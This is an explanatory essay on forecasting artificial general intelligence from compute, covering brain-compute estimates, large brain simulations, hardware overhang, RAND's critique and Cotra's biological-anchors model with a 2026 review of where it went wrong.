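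Kokotajlo accepts that there could be good arguments for a long wait. They would have to show that AI needs some particular property of the brain, and that researchers won't find a way to reproduce it soon after they have the compute. For example, people learn from far less data than neural networks do. On its own that proves little, just as it proved little that aeroplanes waste energy compared with birds. The difference would matter if the world changed too fast for a slow-learning AI ever to get enough experience to run a company, and if larger networks would still learn too slowly. Kokotajlo considers this a respectable argument, though he wasn't persuaded by it.

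His positive evidence is much weaker, as he says himself, because it comes from one invention. Someone who had chosen nuclear fusion would have reached the opposite conclusion. Stars prove that fusion works, and physicists have long known roughly what temperature and pressure it requires, but commercial fusion power still doesn't exist. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be an easier problem.

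Kokotajlo tried to show how simple an aircraft could be with a strong enough engine by describing a U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A low centre of gravity does not steady such a craft, and he later corrected the post. More power might have made the problem easier, but someone would still have had to learn how to control the aircraft.

### A definition that stays put

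Apart from its use in forecasting, the compute definition is also attractive because a threshold in FLOP/s would not move each time a machine passed a test. People tend to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Early computers were called "giant brains" because they could do arithmetic faster than any mathematician. In Cannell's account, people could plausibly have seen planning ahead, as in chess, as the essence of human intelligence until Deep Blue won, then pattern recognition until neural networks began to do it well in 2012, and then language.

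In practice the threshold has moved anyway, because estimates of the brain change. Moravec put the brain at about 10^12 operations a second in the early 1970s, at 10^13 in the 1980s, and at 10^14 in the 1990s. The last increase came when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Under this definition, a supercomputer that performed 2 × 10^13 operations a second would have been an AGI by his second estimate but not by his third.

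Even a stable compute threshold might measure the wrong thing. Cannell's table includes the network of computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum until September 2022 by making enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and it lists the network's capabilities as "Entropy". He estimated that the network had used the equivalent of three million graphics cards for five years, or 5 × 10^28 FLOP, five thousand times his figure for a human lifetime. It could not have held a conversation, even though it ran at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to 300,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

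A measure like this can still be useful for prediction. An engineer in 1890 who plotted engines' power-to-weight ratios could have made a good guess at the date of the first aeroplane, even though an engine alone is not an aeroplane. Shulman similarly uses compute to decide which decades deserve the most attention. But to test whether compute predicts AGI, someone has to recognize AGI when it arrives, and a FLOP/s threshold does not help with that. Moravec did not use one for that purpose either. Writing about Deep Blue and EQP, he said that the evidence for an intelligent mind "lies in the machine's performance, not its makeup".

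## Why might enough compute not be enough?

The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, as much compute as 400 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Scientists use it for meteorology, astronomy and drug discovery. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions also used it to simulate a mouse's cortex, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Fugaku's compute is the same whichever program it runs, so the compute definition counts it as an AGI even when it is idle or running a weather model that can only predict rain.

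If someone had written a program for general intelligence and saved it on Fugaku's disks, we could reasonably call the idle machine an AGI, but only because of the program. Nobody has written that program. A defender of the definition might compare the idle machine to a sleeping mathematician, whom we still call intelligent because she could prove theorems if she woke up. However, her brain already holds everything she has learned, so she only needs to wake up, while Fugaku still needs the program.

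The compute definition therefore fails, unless its defender accepts that a weather computer is an AGI. In that case, we learn nothing about what a machine can do from calling it an AGI. The capability definition avoids this problem, because Fugaku running a weather model would fail any test of general ability. Fugaku also does not refute the hardware forecast, because the forecast is a prediction about what people will do once they have such machines. That prediction is useful only if someone can tell how long the software will take.

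### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky thinks nobody can. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, made his case as a dialogue, most of it imaginary. In one scene, set in 1988, a fictional Moravec expects AGI in about 2010, because supercomputers should by then reach 10^13 operations a second, his estimate for the brain. Yudkowsky's character replies that the date depends on three factors:

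- how much compute is available;
- how much people know about algorithms and cognition;
- how much compute an AGI would require at each level of that knowledge.

Forecasters can extrapolate the speed of computers, because people have recorded it for decades. They can't extrapolate knowledge of algorithms, which has no obvious unit of measurement, or the compute an AGI would require at a given level of that knowledge, because nobody has built an AGI.

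An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s doesn't establish how much compute artificial general intelligence would take, since engineers might need far more than a brain uses, or far less. Yudkowsky is confident that people who understood the subject well enough would need less, partly because a chip can run a very long chain of steps in the time neurons take to run a chain of about a hundred.

In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t in which

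C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here C is the compute available, K is what people know about algorithms, and R is the compute an AGI would need given K. C rises over time, while R falls because people seldom lose knowledge once they have it. C and R should eventually meet, but a forecaster needs both curves to say when.

A made-up example shows how much the missing curve matters. Suppose the largest machine performs 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, and this grows tenfold every four years. In 2030 somebody discovers an algorithm that needs only a thousandth of the compute. The table shows when AGI becomes possible under three guesses about how much compute it would need with 2026 algorithms.

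| FLOP/s needed with 2026 algorithms | Date without the discovery | Date with the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10^27 | 2050 | 2038 |
| 10^30 | 2062 | 2050 |

If AGI needs 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP/s, the discovery saves the twelve years that hardware takes to grow a thousandfold. If it needs 10^24, hardware is already fast enough to run the new algorithm in 2030, so AGI becomes possible as soon as somebody makes the discovery. A forecaster who predicted hardware growth perfectly still couldn't choose between 2030 and 2062.

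Some forecasters deal with this by assuming that algorithms improve steadily. Cotra's model assumes that the compute needed for a given task halves every two to three years. A thousandfold cut is about ten halvings, so it would take 20 to 30 years. Yudkowsky objects that progress hasn't been that smooth. If it had, programmers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute. He doesn't believe they could have, because they had no method that kept improving with that much compute. He makes this argument in a dialogue that doesn't include Cotra's side, since he wrote both parts and left a blank where Open Philanthropy would have answered this point.

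Yudkowsky also thinks that computation is the wrong thing to compare. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy very differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks that comparing computation seems more sensible only because we know less about that difference. The history of computer chess suggests that he goes too far, since more compute made the programs better and more electricity alone would not have.

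The real Moravec was more careful than the fictional one. In the comments on the essay, Christiano quotes a passage from the 1988 book *Mind Children* in which Moravec expects the hardware for a humanlike computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Kokotajlo looked through the book and found that Moravec seems to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038. If that date rests only on hardware, Yudkowsky's argument applies to it too.

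His argument is a reason to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive, not to expect it late, and he thought Cotra's forecast was too late. He doesn't know the missing curve either. In 2021 he mostly expected a GPT-style network the size of a brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since gone well beyond GPT-3, though partly through new training methods.

### Simulations as large as a brain

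Several teams have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, which tests whether size is enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished one such simulation in October 2005. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces his account, which says the model had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. The processors ran through about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles in those 50 days. If each cycle is roughly equivalent to one operation, a computer as fast as Fugaku could have done the same work in about a second.

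The model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, and clusters of its neurons switched between active and quiet states. Izhikevich did not claim that the model could think. In *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* he asks why he ran the simulation, and says he had always been more interested in the smallest, simplest and slowest brain that would show intelligence.

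A company called Intelligence Realm hoped to reach AGI by simulating a brain on volunteers' home computers. By April 2009 it claimed to have simulated more than 700 billion neurons, about eight times as many as a person has. The project did not produce AGI, and its website disappeared after November 2010.

Later simulations ran much faster than Izhikevich's. The table's figures for Japan's K computer come from TOP500. Those for TrueNorth, IBM's brain-like chip, come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). Those for the Digital Brain, which ran on 14,012 graphics chips, come from *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022).

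| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's model | 100 billion | 10^15 | 4.3 million |
| Part of a brain, on the K computer | About 1% of a brain's | About 1% of a brain's | 2,400 |
| TrueNorth network, on an IBM supercomputer | 65 billion | 1.6 × 10^13 | 388 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 4.8 × 10^13 | 65 |

The K computer could perform more than 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a whole brain. It still needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1% of a brain.

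Newer machines can hold more synapses. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* (Tangermann) reports that researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre have shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 10^14 connections, as many as the human cerebral cortex has. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses that ran on most of China's LineShine supercomputer. The team built it to study brain disorders and test possible treatments, not to produce a thinking machine.

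The LineShine simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of its 18,432 nodes. One reason is that neurons send spikes to targets all over the network. The messages between processors average 357 bytes, while the links between nodes work best with packets of several thousand bytes. A supercomputer that matches the brain in theoretical speed may therefore reach only about 1% of that speed when it runs a copy of the brain's wiring.

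Neuromorphic machines, whose chips imitate neural tissue, are meant to avoid this problem. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has connections designed to carry spikes. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that it simulated about a square millimetre of sensory cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, in real time. It could sustain this speed for twelve hours. Scientific American quotes Steve Furber, one of SpiNNaker's designers, as saying that the machine's main purpose is to support "partial brain models".

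Simulating a small patch of cortex doesn't require special chips. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) did it faster than real time on a single ordinary compute node. Even Intel's Hala Point, a much larger neuromorphic machine from 2024, has room for only 1.15 billion neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain.

### What the simulations lack

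Tangermann reports that Thomas Nowotny, of the University of Sussex, accepts that people can make simulations the size of a brain but says "we can’t make simulations of the brain". People mainly lack the information needed to make them.

Nobody has a wiring diagram for a human brain. Researchers have mapped a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They have also mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, according to Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026). A whole brain has several hundred thousand times as many synapses as that sample. Feng and colleagues started from MRI scans, which show the brain's structure and the main routes between its regions, and their program filled in the individual neurons and synapses.

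A complete wiring diagram would still leave out how strong each connection is, and much of what a person has learned depends on those strengths. Izhikevich's brain-sized model had no plasticity, according to *large brain simulations*, so its synapses could not change with experience. The LineShine program saves memory by regenerating synapses from a rule as needed, but no short rule could reproduce the strengths that one person's life has produced. Nobody knows what values to store for those strengths, although the nodes have enough room for them. At one byte each, 10^14 strengths would take up about a hundredth of the nodes' roughly 9.4 petabytes of ordinary memory.

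A brain also needs things to see and do. Spaun, a 2012 model, had only about 2.5 million neurons, one for every 40,000 in Izhikevich's model. But its designers gave it images and an arm to move, and they organized its parts around eight tasks. It could recognize images, copy a drawing and count.

Finally, a newborn's brain takes many years to become an adult's. A twenty-year upbringing would take 1,300 years to simulate at the Digital Brain's speed and 86 million years at the speed of Izhikevich's model. Kurth and colleagues want simulations that run faster than real time because even short-term learning and development take hours or days.

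Neuroscientists are gathering the missing information much more slowly than engineers are building computers. In 2009 Henry Markram, who directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, suggested that an artificial human brain was about ten years away. The project planned to close at the end of 2024, after nearly two decades, and its *News and Press Releases* describes detailed models of two regions of a rat's brain. Stanford has since announced plans for a digital twin of the human brain, but scientists will spend five years collecting the data for it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or useful.

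None of the brain-sized networks met the proposal's requirement of human speed, but running them faster would not have changed what they computed, because a program takes the same steps at any speed. On hardware 65 times faster, the Digital Brain would have produced the same spikes sooner.

The simulations are good evidence that a brain-sized network with roughly realistic neurons and guessed connections is not intelligent. They are much weaker evidence about how much compute the right program would need, because none of them ran that program. The results are consistent with Moravec's view, since he expected that programmers would have to find the software.

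### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when the hardware for AGI is ready before the software. By Cannell's estimates, one already existed in 2022. Someone who no longer defines AGI by compute can still argue that compute determines how much happens once somebody finds the software.

The size of the overhang depends on how much compute each copy of the program needs:

number of copies = total compute ÷ compute per copy

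The data centres that Epoch AI tracks have about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s in total. Ignoring memory limits and other uses of the machines, they could run 30 million copies of an AGI that needed 10^15 FLOP/s, 3,000 copies if it needed 10^19, or three if it needed 10^22. If Byrnes is right, a single gaming card could run an AGI.

The overhang grows the longer the software takes to arrive. If total compute grows tenfold every four years, a ten-year delay means there is enough compute to run about 300 times as many copies. The world might then go from no AGIs to hundreds of millions within weeks, instead of having years to get used to a few expensive ones.

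The usual reply is that the first working AGI may be very inefficient. Developers are unlikely to wait for an efficient program if an inefficient one will run on the largest machine they can get. Kokotajlo similarly expects somebody to scale up existing kinds of model on enormous supercomputers. In that case AGI would arrive when C has only just caught up with R, and the first system would take up nearly the whole machine, leaving little hardware for copies.

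A large overhang can exist on the first day only if R, the compute AGI needs, drops suddenly to well below C, the compute available. In the made-up example, this happens if AGI needs 10^24 FLOP/s with the algorithms of 2026 and the discovery cuts that to 10^21 in 2030. The largest machine then performs 10^22 FLOP/s, so it could run ten copies. If R falls gradually, developers can build an AGI as soon as R equals C, and no overhang has time to form.

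However, an inefficient first AGI might only delay the surge. People could study it to look for ways to run it with less compute, and a thousandfold reduction would let the same hardware run a thousand copies instead of one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly such reductions would come. Neither side needs the compute definition, because both are discussing what happens after somebody has built an AGI.

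### RAND's criticism of compute-based forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, reviews the main ways of forecasting AGI. One is to estimate when available compute will reach some reference point, usually based on the brain. The report concludes that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

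Sarma and colleagues also criticize these models because modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the forecast by decades. They add that better algorithms may matter more than better hardware but are hard to predict, especially when companies keep them secret. Nobody, they note, has systematically replicated the most influential models or tried to break them. But they value the models for using measurable quantities and for making forecasters state their assumptions, which others can then dispute.

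Sarma and colleagues consider setting thresholds for AGI by its inputs, such as compute or energy, but would use them only as a supplementary rule of thumb. Two systems with the same inputs can differ in what they can do, and a company could arrange its work to stay just under a threshold. Officials might still find such thresholds attractive, because they can often observe inputs more easily than abilities.

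The RAND report contains no new experiments, and language models wrote most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. But its main criticism is easy to verify, because neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had a program that could turn a brain's worth of compute into general intelligence. Nobody has shown that this much compute is too little, either.

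## How much compute would it take to train such a system?

Nobody has written a program that would turn a brain's worth of compute into AGI, but AI developers now rarely write such programs by hand. They start with a neural network whose weights are random numbers, have it attempt a task many times, and adjust the weights slightly after each attempt. This process, called training, is almost entirely arithmetic, so a developer with enough compute can use it to produce much of the software as well as to run it.

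People also need years of training before they can design a bridge. According to *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's forecasts went wrong because Moravec ignored training. A computer with as much compute as a brain uses might be able to run a trained mind, but that mind would have to be trained first, which also takes compute.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much compute developers would need to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with 2020 algorithms. She had in mind a model that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. This is not a definition of AGI, but she thought a single model could have that effect only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

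Each of Cotra's estimates starts from an "anchor", usually an amount of computation that biology used to produce human intelligence. She then adjusts it for the differences between brains and machines. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the work, she described her numbers as "very much in flux".

### One human lifetime

The simplest anchor is the computation that one person's brain does while growing up:

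10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The first number is close to Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The second is about 32 years, the time Cotra allows for a person to go from birth to peak productivity. The total is proportional to the brain estimate, so Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Even in 2020, 10^24 FLOP was not very much compute. In 2019, DeepMind had spent around $1 million on about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that a transformative model would need only ten times as much, and she multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000.

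She did so partly because neural networks learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. GPT-3 still used only about a third of a lifetime's compute, because it is much smaller than a brain. Christiano had also roughly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture. Babies may also have a head start, if evolution has given them some idea of what a face looks like or how objects behave.

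Cotra then reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP, or even a few times that, were enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model and made a fortune from it. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's total training compute and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, which raised her median for this anchor from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

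### Horizon length

Most of the weight, 65%, went to a method that starts from the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be an ordinary neural network that used about ten times the brain's FLOP/s when running at human speed. She then estimated how much training a network of that size would need:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. N is the number of lessons it needs. H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in each lesson.

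A lesson here is enough experience to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word of a text can check its guess immediately, so its horizon is about a second. If a network is learning to run a company, it might take years to find out whether a decision was good.

Cotra estimated N from how the data requirements of existing networks had grown with their size. Her central formula was N = 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of weights. She applied it to the smaller problem of training a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With 3 × 10^9 weights, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and an hour per lesson, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost around $200 million, which might explain why nobody had done it.

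For a transformative model, Cotra's central guesses were 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^14 weights, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 lessons. If each lasts 32 seconds, the total is about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra used a wide range for every input, and her median for short horizons was lower, about 10^31 FLOP.

Training takes ten times as much compute if each lesson is ten times longer. Cotra called the length of a lesson, or horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her argument for long horizons is based on the human ability to pick up new skills quickly. Evolution produced that ability by selecting only for survival and reproduction, which took months or years to play out in each animal. Training a network to learn equally well might require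 lessons of similar length.

But developers may be able to avoid long lessons. People who already know which actions lead to good results can reward those actions immediately, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Skills that a network learns from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Cotra says OpenAI's program learned to play Dota very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20. The program won through excellent fast combat, even though its overall strategy was only mediocre.

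Long horizons would also make human speed too slow for training. If a lesson lasts a subjective year, a model that runs at human speed needs a calendar year to finish it, even if many copies run in parallel. Cotra expected a model with such long lessons to process thousands of inputs a second during training, compared with a handful at human speed. A machine that can only just match human speed might therefore be able to run a finished AGI but be too slow to train one.

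### Genomes and worms

The table lists all of Cotra's anchors, with the compute each one requires given the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Human lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10^28 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Network, lessons of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 10 million | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 billion | 10% |
| Network, lessons of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30 billion | 30% |
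| Network, lessons of months to years | 10^38 | 100 trillion | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^17 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | Not estimated | 10% |

Under the genome anchor, the lessons are still long, but the network needs far fewer of them. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution had to find only that much information, not a separate value for every synapse. Cotra argued against this anchor by pointing out that a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. By the same reasoning, researchers should have been able to train the fast video-game learner for a little over $2 million, but several groups had tried something similar and none had succeeded.

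The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

At its theoretical maximum speed, Colossus 2 would take about a trillion years to do this. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, and some readers have treated 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound.

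The evolutionary anchor, which counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, isn't a safe upper bound on training compute. Animals evolved in a world that already had weather, food and predators, but a developer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate them. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that it is hard to justify leaving this out, since simulating such a world would take much more compute than simulating an Atari game. One critic who allowed for a simulation of every molecule on Earth arrived at 10^60 FLOP. Another objection is that the total isn't a relevant measure, because it consists largely of computation by worms, which has little to do with how humans evolved. On the other hand, evolution did not minimize computation, and a designer could use smaller populations and clearer tests of ability.

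### From FLOP to a date

To get a date, Cotra needed to know when somebody could afford each amount of compute. A model becomes affordable in the first year in which

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar ≥ training FLOP required

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarizes her assumptions about how these three quantities change after 2025. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years and eventually levels off. Every two to three years, better algorithms halve the FLOP required for training, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

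Together these trends make a developer's effective compute grow about tenfold every two and a half years. As long as they continue, an anchor that requires 10,000 times as much compute as another delays the date by about ten years, which is why anchors so far apart lead to dates within the same century. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the evolution anchor alone gives a 50% chance by about 2090, and every other approach gives at least 50% by 2060.

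After combining the anchors, Cotra estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if training it needed more compute than evolution had used.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, drew a looser conclusion on his blog, Cold Takes. He expected AI models to become comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so, and thought even the most expensive anchors would probably become affordable this century. Both claims depend on fewer guesses than the median does.

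By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review published in February 2026 on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

### Models that have passed a lifetime

The unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP is now well within reach. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many recent models, including GPT-4, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The table compares these estimates with the lifetime anchor.

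| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, training GPT-4 took a fifth of the compute a brain uses in a lifetime, and training Grok 4 took five lifetimes' worth. By Cannell's estimate of 10^25 FLOP per lifetime, GPT-4 took two lifetimes' worth and Grok 4 took fifty. Grok 4 took at least a lifetime's worth by every estimate in Carlsmith's main range, but less than that by Dettmers's estimate.

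Adding a training requirement to the compute definition would not fix its fault, which is that it counts operations without measuring what they accomplish. If a machine were AGI once it had a brain's running compute and a lifetime's training, AGI would have arrived by 2022, with PaLM, though hardly anyone thought so at the time.

If PaLM was not AGI, a human lifetime's worth of compute isn't enough to produce AGI with the methods Google used. Those methods may be inefficient. GPT-3 was trained on a hundred times as much text as a person could read, and Cotra still judged it much less useful than a person in virtually every job that depends on language. A method that needs so many examples probably wastes a lot of compute processing them.

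Or the lifetime anchor may leave out some of the compute required. A baby's brain comes with an architecture and instincts that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the lifetime figure includes no compute for finding them. The small size of the genome limits how much information a baby can inherit, but not how hard that information was to find, just as a password of only a few bytes can take a computer centuries to guess.

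More than one of these explanations could be true, and we can't determine from the models in the table how much each one contributes. To separate them, researchers would need an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child. If it could do so from scratch with 10^24 FLOP, the anchor would be correct and the problem would lie in today's methods.

### Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people could understand it, and that nobody has discovered it yet. He thinks such an algorithm may exist, though he isn't fully confident of any of these assumptions. If they are true, most of Cotra's reasons for distrusting the lifetime anchor no longer apply.

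The amount of data that neural networks need would then be irrelevant, because a brain-like algorithm should learn from about as much data as a brain does. It also wouldn't matter that no company had trained a transformative model for $10 million, since companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. GPT-4 and Grok 4 wouldn't be relevant either, because they use a different kind of algorithm.

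Byrnes also thinks that Cotra counted machines' inefficiency twice when she multiplied by 1,000, because Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need. On the hardware Byrnes had in mind, that much computation would draw about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts. Raising the figure to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human inventions are generally a thousand times less efficient than natural ones, would count the inefficiency again.

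This is a good objection to the comparison with manufacturing energy. It doesn't answer Cotra's point about what babies inherit, because Carlsmith's figure covers the compute a brain uses to run and doesn't account for how the brain got its design.

Byrnes would multiply by a number well below one because simulating neurons is a wasteful way to get their results. He lowers Carlsmith's estimate of running compute for the same reason. For example, one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ), can replace a ring of thirty neurons around which a wave of activity circulates.

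Byrnes concludes that training could plausibly cost less than $10 million and that developers could plausibly get from the discovery to industrial-scale systems in under ten years. By "plausibly" he means a chance of more than 25%. He allows about three to six years for building the tools, based on how long neural networks took to develop in the 2010s. Training itself need not take long. AlphaStar's hardware did 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so it could do 10^24 in 140 days, and the learner would go through about 80 seconds of experience every second. This assumes the work can be split among many chips as easily as DeepMind split AlphaStar's, which Byrnes is less sure of.

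His defence makes the anchor hard to refute, because he can say that any model that passes 10^24 FLOP and falls short of AGI used the wrong algorithm. It also makes the anchor useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. If Byrnes is right, the compute for training AGI has been affordable since about 2019, and the whole delay comes from missing knowledge. Yudkowsky says nobody can extrapolate the growth of that knowledge.

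### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026 many people expected AGI much sooner than 2050. In his review, Alexander asked which of Cotra's assumptions had failed and found that most had held up. AI improved mainly because companies used more compute, as she expected. She was also roughly right about how much they would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper.

Her largest error was about algorithms. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates 200%. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, or by half about every eight months.

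Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained several image classifiers to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research suggested that such a test would understate it, because algorithms improve slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, and up to ten times faster on hard ones.

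She also left out the growing length of training runs. Alexander takes the corrected figures from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. He and Cotra had both expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gives 2030.

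A rough calculation shows how much each correction matters. Suppose that a transformative model needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is Cotra's median for lessons lasting hours to days. Suppose also that the largest training run in 2025 was Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The first row uses Cotra's slower growth rates for the years after 2025 but leaves out her limits on spending and progress.

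| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 2043 |
| 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 2036 |
| 1.9 times | 3 times | 2032 |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 2030 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's forecast brings its date forward by eleven years. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the forecast might depend on one or two inputs, though his main concern was Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, thought the forecast was overconfident because Cotra had used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range.

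At the new rate of threefold a year, algorithms improved 243-fold in five years, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, even after Cotra's thousandfold allowance and her later adjustment. The lifetime anchor therefore now looks too low for ordinary neural networks. The next anchor, with lessons of seconds to minutes, has a median of 10^31, which training runs would reach around 2027 if the trends continue.

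Alexander thinks we can already rule out that anchor, because AI systems do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a lesson in training, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. As she pointed out, a model trained on short lessons may be able to handle long tasks. And if developers have not yet used 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms, it is too early to conclude that this much compute would not be enough.

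The 2030 date is also untested. Crox corrected the measurable growth rate of compute but kept the biological estimates of how much compute AGI needs, which nobody can check until someone builds AGI. Alexander's remark that 2030 "matches the current vibes" means only that the model's date now matches popular opinion.

#### Do the anchors matter?

Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. If we keep only the anchor that assumes a brain-sized network and lessons lasting hours to days, the forecast hardly changes. He is unsure whether this shows that the method works or that Cotra was lucky.

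One reply to his review argues that we should worry about the extremes cancelling out. An economist might forecast growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that Christ returns and abolishes work and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and make everyone rich. Those extremes might cancel, but we would stop trusting the 2.5% as well. Averaging several guesses reduces the error only if the guesser has some idea of the answer. Someone estimating the number of car dealerships in America can multiply five guesses that are each off by a factor of two and usually end up within a factor of five, but Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

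That criticism seems too harsh for the neural-network anchors, which Cotra based on measurements of how real networks learn. It is fair for the evolution anchor, though that anchor had only a tenth of the weight.

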